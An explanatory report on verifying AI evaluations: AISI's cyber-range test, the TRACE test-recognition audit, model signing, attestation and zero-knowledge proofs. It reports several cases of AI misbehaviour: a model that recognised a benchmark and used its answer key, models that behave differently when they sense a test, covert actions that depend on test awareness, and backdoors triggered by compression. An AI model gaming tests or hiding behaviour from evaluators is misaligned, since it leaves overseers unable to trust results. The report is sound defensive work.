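The most serious blank is the version field. According to Thesis9, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, four days after AISI finished testing. OpenAI said it then launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk cybersecurity requests. It also offers approved security professionals a more permissive version through a programme called Daybreak. There are at least three configurations, and AISI tested the one without cyber safeguards. Without a snapshot identifier, an outsider also cannot establish whether the launched weights are the ones AISI tested.

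AISI tested two other models, each of which would need its own entry. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. Excluding that run is reasonable, but an entry that gave only "100%" would leave out the exclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI cautioned that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. OpenAI had been serving two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol since August, so the name alone is not enough to identify which one failed.

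The missing margin of error is easy to calculate. If the twelve runs were independent, a standard 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is 74% to 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's eleven completed runs, the lower limit is 72%. These figures apply only to further runs on the same range under the same conditions.

Those conditions favoured the models in several ways. The range had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked poorly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into an outer machine. As Thesis9 notes, AISI said this effectively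 put the models in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. In the next edition, AISI plans to test models separately with and without a foothold, and those results should have their own record, with a link from the old one.

The models also had no internet access, no human guidance and a limited budget, which may have held them back, so AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". An entry that listed only the conditions that made the test easier would make the models look weaker than AISI believes they are.

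### Why a result is a claim with conditions

In AISI's evaluation, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra took over part of one simulated network in twelve runs. The model was running without its cyber safeguards and started with more access than intended, and nobody was defending the network. Shortening the entry to "GPT-6.2 Astra can hack a well-defended company" would present this result as a fixed property of the model. Dropping any of the conditions makes a different claim, which the twelve runs may not support.

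Some test conditions are harder to see because the model reacts to them. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that frontier models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was working on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research, when it inferred from the style of the questions that it was taking a benchmark. It identified which one, found the answer key and used it.

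Models do not always mention that they suspect a test. Anthropic's researchers found signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity on about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. These figures show that the model represented tests and real conversations differently, but not that it acted differently in them.

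An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research comes closer to showing that a model's reasoning about whether it is being tested affects its behaviour. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and fewer when they introduced it. A low rate of deception in a test may therefore be partly due to the model recognising the test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues measure this problem with the evaluation differential, ED = T − D, where T is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like settings and D is how often it occurs in settings that resemble ordinary use. Both rates are for the same behaviour of the same model on comparable tasks. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and its developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If other evidence puts ED at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the claim is false even though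 the test seemed to confirm it.

An evaluator has to report results for test-like settings and ordinary use separately, because an average over both can hide a difference between them, however many runs it includes. Suppose model A behaves safely in every test-like setting and never in ordinary use, while model B behaves safely half the time in both. If the evaluator draws equally on the two settings and reports only the average, both models score 50%, even though ED is 100 points for A and zero for B.

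Vishwarupe and colleagues turn this into an audit procedure, TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation). It takes a published safety claim and produces a version that the evidence can support.

1. The auditor copies the claim word for word and specifies the behaviour, the scoring rule, the model version and the intended use. The auditor also notes what kind of claim it is, for example that a model can do something, or that it does so less often than some limit.

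2. The auditor builds a test-like setting and one that resembles ordinary use, then asks independent raters to tell them apart without labels. This produces a list of cues that might give the test away. If no credible version of ordinary use is possible, the effect of the setting remains undetermined.

3. The auditor gathers what evidence the available access allows. Anyone with API access can compare behaviour and read the model's remarks about being tested, but examining its internal activity usually requires the developer's help.

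4. The auditor repeats the original tasks in the ordinary-use setting on the same model version and estimates ED with its margin of error. Removing the cues one at a time then shows which of them affect the result.

5. The auditor publishes the original claim beside the restricted one and explains the change. A claim that a model can do something usually survives, at least for the conditions of the test. A claim about how often it does so becomes weaker. A claim that a rate stays below a limit may have to be withdrawn for ordinary use altogether.

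6. In a proposed extension, a claim registry gives every claim in a system card its own identifier. The identifier links to the behaviour, the scoring rule, both settings, the evidence and the claim's current status. Later auditors can then revise one claim without rewriting the whole safety report.

A model registry could use the same structure by attaching each claim to a version identifier. For example, if correcting the router error in Zero Energy and repeating the evaluation changed the result, AISI could amend its claim about breaking in and leave its findings about moving through the network in place.

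The central Zero Energy claim would probably still hold in light of TRACE, because it concerns what the model can do. If GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the range and held back, its real ability is greater than the result shows. If it attacked more readily because it recognised a simulation, the result still demonstrates ability but is weaker evidence of whether the model would attack a real company. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because a model can get the same score by holding back or by lacking the skill.

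TRACE has not yet had a full trial. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied it to three incidents from public reports and took no new measurements. For OpenAI's work with Apollo, they concluded that training had reduced covert actions under the reported test conditions, but that nobody could infer the same reduction in ordinary use. They could not tell from the published data whether the rate of covert actions in ordinary use would exceed any particular limit.

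The procedure also depends heavily on who defines ordinary use. A developer that defines it can pick a setting in which its model behaves well, so Vishwarupe and colleagues want independent auditors to be able to challenge the definition. Developers could also train models to ignore the known cues without making them behave consistently elsewhere. The proposed defences, such as keeping some tests secret and changing the cues over time, reduce this risk but do not remove it.

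An evaluator can include the most useful parts of TRACE in a registry entry without running the whole audit. TRACE's minimum report includes the date of access, sampling settings, tools, number of queries and any excluded cases, all of which fit the fields above. The configuration field could also state whether the evaluator looked for signs that the model recognized the test, which would be informative even if the answer were "not checked".

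### Systems with many changing parts

An evaluator can fill in all these fields only if it can describe the system it tested. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) asks what a registry should store about systems made of many changing parts, and how anyone could verify it. Registry designers have yet to answer these questions.

A product with two sets of weights, three system prompts, four filter settings and five levels of reasoning effort has 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 configurations, even without counting tools. No evaluator will test them all. If every change produced a new entry, most entries would have no results. But if one entry covered all 120, readers would again see results for systems that nobody had tested.

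A workable compromise is to list the parts of the configuration the evaluator used, with an identifier for each, and to log later changes beside the list. A customer could then see that the weights are the same as in the test but that the developer has since replaced the system prompt. The customer would still need to know whether the new prompt matters. Evaluators could help by changing one part at a time, as TRACE does with cues, and recording which parts altered the result. Such a test would have shown that Grok 4.20's system prompt mattered, but it would miss effects that appear only when several parts change together.

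A developer can freeze the files that hold weights, prompts and filter rules, and an inspector can compare them with a stored copy. This is not possible for a part such as a web search tool, because it returns different pages every day and another company often runs it. For such parts, the entry can give only the supplier, the settings and the dates of the test, so nobody can later recreate the tested system exactly. If a product passes some requests to another model, as Claude Fable 5 does, the parts list has to include both models and the rule that chooses between them.

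Verification is the harder problem, because the developer is usually the only party that knows every part of the deployed system. Anthropic's covert limits on Fable 5 were part of that system, but a configuration field that Anthropic filled in itself would probably have omitted them. An inspector with access to the software that runs the service might have found them, but a customer comparing the entry with the product would have been unlikely to.

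## Identifying a model by its weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a copy and check whether it matches the one an evaluator tested. The name isn't enough to identify a model, because other people can upload altered copies under a similar one. In *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation, Mihai Maruseac describes malicious "Llama" models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Security researchers, not Meta, had uploaded them to show that people can't rely on the name.

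### Computing a digest

A digest, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Everyone who runs it on the same file gets the same string. According to NIST's *FIPS PUB 180*, the US government standard for these methods, it is computationally infeasible to find a file with a given digest, or two files that share one. Any change to a file will almost certainly change its digest.

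If an evaluator and a user compute the same digest, they can be confident that they have the same file. They cannot learn from the digest who made the file or how the model behaves. They also cannot use digests to judge how much two files differ, because changing one weight out of billions changes the digest as much as replacing the entire model would.

### Combining the digests of many files

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and a tokenizer, which divides text into the units the model processes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that signing each file separately would let someone combine genuine files that were never meant to work together. A registry therefore needs one digest for the whole set.

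The simplest way to get a single digest for all of a model's files is to list each file with its digest, then compute a digest of the list. Changing any file changes its line in the list, and so changes the final digest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), calls the list a manifest and the final digest a root hash. Users who need only some of the files can check just those against the manifest.

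A Merkle tree combines digests in pairs. Suppose four files have the digests A, B, C and D. A program computes AB from A and B, CD from C and D, and then the root from AB and CD. To prove that the third file belongs to the set, someone needs to supply only D and AB. The verifier computes C from the file, combines it with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get a root. If it matches the published root, the file belongs to the set.

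This saves little over sending the whole list for a folder of fifty files, but it replaces about a million digests with twenty when the list has 2^20 entries.

### Signing the result

A developer or evaluator signs a manifest with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact manifest, but not that the model is safe or that nobody tampered with it beforehand. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by corrupting a saved checkpoint. If nobody noticed, the company could put a valid signature on the damaged model. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication, which would at least expose changes made between the two.

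The signer of a model may not be its developer. The chip company NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog with its own key, and NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 there. A user who checks that signature learns that NVIDIA published the files, but must still trust NVIDIA that they came from Meta.

Anyone who steals a private key can sign as its owner. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by using temporary keys. The signer logs in through an account such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the private key exists only in the computer's memory. But an attacker who takes over the account can still sign as its owner, so the owner needs a way to find out when this happens.

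### Recording it in a transparency log

Sigstore stores each signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list that its operator can add to but cannot alter without detection. An entry shows that a signature existed before a certain time. The log is a Merkle tree, and its operator regularly signs and publishes the root.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how to check such a log as it grows. It was written for the certificates that identify websites, but the method works for any records. Suppose a log had four entries when a user last looked and now has seven. The operator supplies one digest that covers the three new entries, and the user combines it with the old root. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries have not changed.

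With such a log, an evaluator could not quietly delete an approval after the model caused harm, or backdate a warning. But the log would also preserve false results. Its operator could also show different lists to different people, so Laurie and colleagues say that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party. Independent witnesses could make this deception harder, but Sigstore had not yet added them when it released an early version of its redesigned log. Developers also have to check the log for signatures in their own name, or they will not notice forged ones.

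Signature methods can also become unsafe over time. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, and the companies urged a faster move to them. If someone broke the method a registry used, they could forge new evaluation records. Saved copies of the log's earlier roots would still help show which records predated the break. A registry that keeps records for many years should therefore be able to change its signature method and re-sign old entries.

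### An open-weight model from test to download

Suppose an evaluator tests a downloadable model and a hospital later wants to use it.

1. The evaluator computes the manifest and root digest from the copy it is about to test. If it took the digest from the developer's website, the record would show only which files the developer said it had published.

2. After testing, the evaluator writes a statement that contains the root digest, the test conditions and the result. CoSAI's guide provides a suitable form for this: "model X has property P, as attested by identity A".

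3. The evaluator signs the statement and submits it to a transparency log. The registry adds the statement and the manifest to the model's entry.

4. The hospital downloads the model. It can use any website, because the later steps will reveal a substitution.

5. The hospital looks up the entry, checks that the signature belongs to an evaluator it trusts, and confirms that the log includes the statement. It should not take the expected digest from the download page, where anyone able to replace the model could probably replace the digest too.

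6. The hospital recomputes the digests of its own files and compares them with the manifest. If all of them match, it has the files that the evaluator tested. If one differs, the manifest shows which.

7. The hospital repeats the comparison just before loading the model, in case somebody has altered the files on its own computers.

Red Hat demonstrates the comparison with a small IBM model, granite-3.2-2b-instruct. It signs the model, verifies it, deletes one configuration file and verifies it again. The second check fails even though the weights are intact. This strictness is useful because configuration can affect behaviour, but a harmless extra file can also cause a mismatch. A registry should specify which files its digest covers.

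Even after a perfect match, the hospital has to reproduce the system prompt, filters and other settings from the evaluation record.

An evaluator that can only send requests to the developer's servers doesn't have the model's files, so it can't compute the digest and the developer would have to supply it. If Meta had given LMArena the correct digest of its experimental Llama 4 Maverick, anyone who downloaded the public version could have discovered the difference by comparing digests. LMArena would still have needed a way to confirm that the digest belonged to the model answering its users.

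### Model signing in 2025 and 2026

The tools for most of these steps exist. In April 2025, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a model-signing program it developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The program can use Sigstore. That June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format so that other programs could create and check the same signatures.

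Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalog. IBM signs every Granite 4.0 checkpoint on Hugging Face, although its *Signature verification* page calls the feature "experimental". OpenSSF's progress report, *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026), names the AI developer Cohere as another adopter. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that automatically signs each upload with the uploader's identity.

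These signatures mainly show who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. In July 2026, Maruseac said that the next major version would also carry signed evaluation results and records of how one model was made from another. It would keep them all in one file, because a model with a long history might otherwise need dozens. The developers were still debating the format. One proposal puts each signed statement on its own line, but anyone, such as a distributor, could then delete a bad evaluation without invalidating the remaining signatures. Users would need to compare the file with a registry or log to notice the omission.

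Maruseac said the project also needed more model-sharing sites and software frameworks to support signing. Frameworks could eventually check signatures whenever they load a model, which would protect people who never run the check themselves.

### When an exact match fails

Many people use altered copies of open-weight models, and converting a model to another file format changes its digest even if every weight stays the same. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes computing a digest from the weights themselves, in a standard order. This digest could be the same for both formats if the numbers and their precision were unchanged. But it would miss changes to the configuration, so a registry would need both kinds of digest.

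| Change | Digest of all files | Digest of weights alone | Likely effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the description file | Changes | Stays the same | None |
| Editing the configuration or tokenizer | Changes | Stays the same | None to severe |
| Converting the format at the same precision | Changes | Stays the same | Usually little or none |
| Quantization (rounding the weights) | Changes | Changes | Varies by task |
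| Fine-tuning (further training) | Changes | Changes | Often large, and usually intended |

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compared a compressed, four-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B with a 16-bit version. On a general-knowledge benchmark, the four-bit copy answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the 16-bit version 58.9%. The two set-ups allowed different amounts of text in the model's context, so compression may not explain the whole gap. Two more runs of the four-bit copy scored 52.6% and 48.6%, which shows how much chance affected the results. On a toxicity test, 2.4% of the four-bit copy's responses were toxic, compared with 2.6% for the 16-bit version, a difference of one response in 500.

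A customer who used the 16-bit results to judge the compressed copy would have estimated its toxicity almost correctly but overestimated its accuracy by several points. The customer could not have told from the digests which result would still apply.

Attackers can also build a model that seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves once compressed. Sharif cites research in which they did this with a success rate of 88.7%. Even an evaluator who tested such a model thoroughly at full precision and reported the results honestly could falsely reassure everyone who runs a compressed copy.

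### Lineage records

A lineage record links a derived model to its parent. It contains at least the digests of both models, the method used to produce the derived model and the signature of whoever produced it. CoSAI recommends a new signature for every derived model because the parent's signature does not cover the new files.

Unless someone can check the conversion, people who use the record have to trust whoever signed it. Schnabl and colleagues make the conversion checkable by compressing the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove which code it has loaded. The environment computes digests of the original and the compressed copy, and publishes a signed statement that the copy came from the original. Open weights may allow a simpler check, because anyone can repeat the conversion and compare digests if it always gives the same output.

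Neither check shows that the two models behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could have a compressed copy audited, deploy the original, and use the lineage record to convince others that the audit is a valid approximation. Their accuracy figures are a reason for caution. The record proves that the copy came from the original, but only tests of both versions can show how well the audit results apply to the original.

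Sharif would also include the rounding error in each layer of the network, so that users could reject a copy with unusually large errors. This might catch crude tampering, but an attacker could design the original model so that ordinary rounding triggers harmful behaviour, and the errors would then look normal. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and was valid only until October 2, 2026.

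Lineage records are more useful for spreading warnings than approval. If an evaluator finds a hidden flaw in a model, a registry can use these records to find every listed descendant and mark it for review. Descendants still need their own tests even if the evaluator finds no flaw in the parent. A registry could show the parent's results on a descendant's page, as long as it labels them as the parent's.

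### The authenticity field in the EU form

Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to help them comply with the AI Act. The code's *Model Documentation Form* has a "Model authenticity" field for evidence showing where the model came from and that it is genuine. The examples given are "a secure hash if binaries are distributed, or the URL endpoint" for a service. Developers have to provide this evidence only "where available".

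For downloadable models, a digest in this field could support the whole comparison described above. But the companies that build products on the model, which are best placed to make that comparison, may never see the digest. The form marks the authenticity evidence for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, but not for these companies. They are entitled to the model's name and the names of the versions covered. A form that covers several versions would also need a digest for each.

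The commitment does not cover many open-weight models. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories do not have to keep this documentation for free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk. Users of those models could easily check a digest, but the code does not require developers to record one.

A web address is much weaker evidence than a digest. It identifies where customers send their requests, and a secure connection can confirm that they have reached the right company. But the company can replace the model without changing the address, just as DeepSeek put ten releases behind one identifier. A regulator with only the address on file could not detect the change.

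Customers of an online service never receive the weights, so they cannot compute a digest. The provider could publish the digest of the model it claims to run, but customers would need separate evidence, such as attestation from the provider's hardware, that this model produced their answers.

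## Proving that an online service runs the evaluated model

Most people reach frontier models over the internet, where they cannot check the weights themselves. As evidence of which model is running, a provider can use a processor that signs a statement about what it has loaded, or attach a mathematical proof that a particular set of weights produced the reply. By 2026 the signed statements added little to the computation needed to run a model, but users still had to trust the processor's manufacturer. Proofs do not require that trust, though producing them takes dozens of times as much computation as running the model.

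### How attestation works

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the memory and stops other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing what is inside. This lets a company run a program on someone else's computer without the owner being able to see or alter the program.

Outsiders can also ask the hardware for evidence of what it is running, through a procedure known as remote attestation. When the environment starts, the processor computes a digest of the software it has loaded, known as a measurement. It signs the measurement together with a nonce, a random number that the user has just chosen. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed statement as

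σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce)

where sk is a private key that never leaves the hardware. The user's software then makes three checks, which Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, sets out. The signature has to trace back to the manufacturer, the measurement has to match software that the user already accepts, and the nonce has to be the one the user sent. Without the nonce, a provider could save one genuine statement and replay it after switching models.

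A measurement of the starting software does not cover weights loaded later, so the program in the environment has to compute the weights' digest and include it in a signed statement. Duddu and He also sign a digest that combines the system prompt, the user's input, the statement about the weights and the model's output. A hospital that received such a statement with a reply could look up the weights' digest in a registry and find the evaluation record.

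Getting a new hardware signature for every reply would be slow. In Duddu and He's design, the environment creates its own signing key, the hardware attests to that key once, and the environment uses it to sign all later replies. The program also computes the digest of the weights only once, at startup.

### Attestable Audits, step by step

Schnabl and colleagues used these tools to link an evaluation to the service customers later use. They assumed that the provider would keep its weights secret, the auditor would keep its test secret, and both would use a third company's computers. Their design has three protocols, for preparing the model, auditing it and answering users. This section treats publishing the result as a separate step, although in their design it is the last part of the audit.

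1. Preparing the model. This step is optional, for models that are too large for the environment. A fresh environment creates encryption keys and publishes an attestation that includes the public one. The provider checks the attestation and uploads the model in a form that only this environment can decrypt. The environment compresses the model, returns the encrypted copy to the provider, and publishes a signed lineage record.

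2. Running the audit. A second environment publishes its own key. The provider uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test, which consists of code and data. The environment runs them in a sandbox, a walled-off area from which malicious code in the model or the test cannot tamper with the measurements. The test produces a single overall score.

3. Publishing the result. The environment sends the score and a signed statement to a transparency log, then shuts down.

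4. Answering a user. A third environment downloads the earlier statements from the log and includes them in its own attestation. The provider uploads the model, and the environment shuts down if the digest does not match the one on record. The user then sends an encrypted prompt. The environment returns the reply with a signed statement that covers the model's digest, the prompt, the reply and the audit score.

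Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a user harmed by a reply could show that last statement to a regulator. The auditor could then no longer blame the harm on an untested version.

The third step of the written protocol has a gap. Schnabl and colleagues describe the signed statement as tying the score to the model and the test, but in their detailed listing the environment signs only the digests of the model and the test, and publishes the score separately. Someone able to alter the published score could therefore put a false one beside a genuine signature. Including the score in the signed data would fix this, and the protocol already includes replies in the signed data in the fourth step.

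### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE that runs on ordinary processors (CPUs). They ran the compressed, four-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they ran the same copy on a CPU without an enclave and a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that providers normally use.

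| | Enclave | CPU without enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The reported overhead is 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but that figure is for a CPU without an enclave ($2.61 ÷ $0.12). Inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. Most of this increase came from using a CPU. The enclave was only 10% slower than the same number of unprotected CPU cores, although it needed a machine that cost twice as much per hour.

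The enclave scored 51.4% on general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the GPU. Much of this gap came from answers that the scoring program could not read. Without those answers, the enclave scored 57.4%.

The prototype was far too slow for the evaluations that AI institutes now run. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run on the Zero Energy cyber range. At the prototype's 1.84 tokens a second, one run would take about 460 days. The design suits tests that a program can run on a fixed set of questions and reduce to one score. It would be harder to use for work by human testers or an attack on a simulated network.

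The design would also need to change to serve users. It starts a fresh environment for every session so that nothing from one conversation can leak into another, but copying even the small compressed model into the enclave took up to two minutes. A provider with a much larger model would probably have to keep it loaded and separate its users in some other way.

### Confidential computing on GPUs in 2026

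Schnabl and colleagues expected a production version on suitable GPUs to have an overhead as small as fivefold. In 2025, when they wrote, such GPUs could not yet work together under protection, so the model had to fit on one GPU.

By June 2026 neither limit applied to inference on a single machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on up to eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips and compared throughput with the protection on and off on the same machine. With well-configured software, protection cut throughput by about 1% to 3%. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, lost about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight. They also tested a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion weights, about fifty times as many as the model in the 2025 prototype.

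The GPUs calculate at almost full speed under protection. The extra time comes from encrypting traffic between the CPU and the GPUs and among the GPUs. Each command to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a simplified model that sent about 181 commands at every step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands so the CPU could send them together, the step took 1.04 times as long. Standard software without such changes lost 30% to 40% of its throughput. A provider that switched protection on without changing its software could wrongly conclude that attestation always causes a large slowdown.

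Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, tested speed, not security. They did not measure how long attestation and startup take, or the overhead of spreading a model over several machines. A separate benchmark of an older chip, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), also reports a fairly stable loss of throughput. In its tests, the larger of the two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on.

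Cloud companies have begun to sell this kind of service. Bicakci describes Microsoft's Azure Confidential AI Inferencing, which runs a language model inside a TEE. Microsoft publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt, and outsiders can check the running service against it. None of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's survey offered a comparable check on its own models. To use evidence like Microsoft's, a registry would only need to list the same model digest in an entry with an evaluation record.

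### Zero-knowledge proofs of an evaluation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it computed a language model's output correctly without revealing the model's weights. The user can check the proof on an ordinary computer and does not have to trust a chip's manufacturer.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, worked out how to use such proofs for evaluations.

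1. Commitment. The provider turns the model into a circuit, a fixed series of arithmetic operations, and publishes a digest of the weights. This setup also creates a key for making proofs and another for checking them.

2. Proof. The provider runs the model on each test question. For each answer it computes a proof that weights with the published digest turn this question into this answer.

3. Check. Anyone with the checking key can verify the proofs and work out the score, without seeing the weights.

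4. Use. When a customer wants evidence about a later reply, the provider makes a proof for that prompt and reply. If the digest is the same, the evaluated weights produced the reply.

A provider can publish the proofs for all the answers or combine them into one proof of the overall score. Publishing every answer lets outsiders look for problems that can't be seen in the score, such as a facial recognition system making more mistakes with some groups of people. But competitors could use the answers to train a copy of the model.

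Generating a proof takes much longer than generating a reply, so South and colleagues suggest that the provider reply at once and send the proof later. Customers could also request proofs for only some replies. If a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of its replies and customers check 60 replies at random, the chance that they pick at least one substituted reply is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If a proof costs 50 times as much as a reply, proving one reply in a thousand adds only 5% to the provider's computing bill. Random checks work only if the provider cannot predict which replies customers will check.

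*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended proofs to training. A developer commits to its training data, proves that training on those data produced the weights, and can then prove that its answers to questions about the data or weights are correct. For example, a publisher could learn whether the data included its books, which no test of the finished model can reliably establish. The method does reveal the model's architecture. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds, but computing one for a single training image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision.

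Both teams worked with small models. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used image classifiers and a simple recommender system, and the language models South and colleagues tried were about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

### The largest models proved since

Another system from 2024, zkLLM, could handle language models with up to 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama 2 7B. In November 2026, two new systems improved greatly on zkLLM.

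*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the FlashProve prototype. Anthropic released it as open-source software, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). FlashProve can prove that a reply came from a four-bit copy of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented the other system and compared the two.

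| System | Largest model proved | Proving speed | Size of a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | About 111 tokens a second on one H100 GPU | About 19 megabytes | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | About 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens | No |

FlashProve can handle the larger model, but its proofs cover less of each reply. By default, a proof checks only whether a single token is the one the model rates most likely. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. Neither setting covers sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that makes a chatbot's answers vary. A reply still passes if the provider cuts it short. FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, far less text than an agent reads during a long task.

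A Sable proof covers every token in a reply, as well as the random choices and the point at which the model stopped, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Making the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and Solberg puts the cost for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. But each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and an outsider could recover secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, which makes Sable unsuitable for most commercial frontier models.

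Many companies also sell access to open-weight models, which have no secret weights to protect. With Sable, anyone can recompute the commitment from a public copy of the model. An evaluator could put the commitment in a registry entry, and customers of any host could check replies against it.

### Proofs about a slightly different model

Providers normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers during the calculation. The rounding depends on the hardware and on how many requests the machine is handling, so the same prompt can give slightly different results. Sable and FlashProve need a calculation that gives exactly the same result every time, so they replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and prove that replies came from that version.

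The replacement usually, but not always, behaves like the original. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. Solberg tested two Qwen3 models on general knowledge and school mathematics, and their whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals.

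A registry should treat the whole-number version as a separate model version, like any other compressed copy. The provider has to serve the same whole-number version that the evaluator tests. If the evaluator tested only the original, even a valid proof would link the reply to a version that nobody had evaluated.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the replacement. The provider commits to the weights it actually runs, along with its hidden prompts and sampling rule, and serves customers as usual. Afterwards, it proves that a random sample of the calculations was done correctly, allowing for normal rounding. Anyone who checks the proof can be almost certain that the share of incorrect calculations is below a chosen limit.

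Under the default settings, that limit is 50%, so a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Song argues that common forms of cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, would fail because they affect nearly all of the calculations. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. Song has demonstrated the method mainly on small models. A proof for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds with fewer samples.

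### What users still have to trust

With a TEE, users depend on the hardware manufacturer. Anyone who extracted the signing key from a genuine chip could sign false statements about any model. The risk is greater here than in ordinary cloud computing, because the provider is the party that users want to check, and it may have the chips in its own building. Schnabl and colleagues cite successful attacks on several kinds of TEE. They suggest running an audit on hardware from several manufacturers so that users can choose which to trust, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then expose the weights and the test questions.

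Song adds that attestation works only on certain GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A provider that runs its models on those chips would need another method.

Proofs don't require trust in the hardware, but they do depend on the software that makes and checks them. The mathematics of FlashProve's protocol has been verified by computer, but the programs that carry it out have only been tested and could still contain mistakes.

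Neither method shows that the test was good. In Attestable Audits the test stays secret, so a user sees a score and a digest of questions that only the auditor and perhaps a regulator have read. A lazy auditor could get a genuine signature for a trivial test. Auditors could reduce this problem by publishing each test when they retire it, so that anyone could compare it with the digest. A model that recognises the test and behaves better than usual would also receive a valid certificate.

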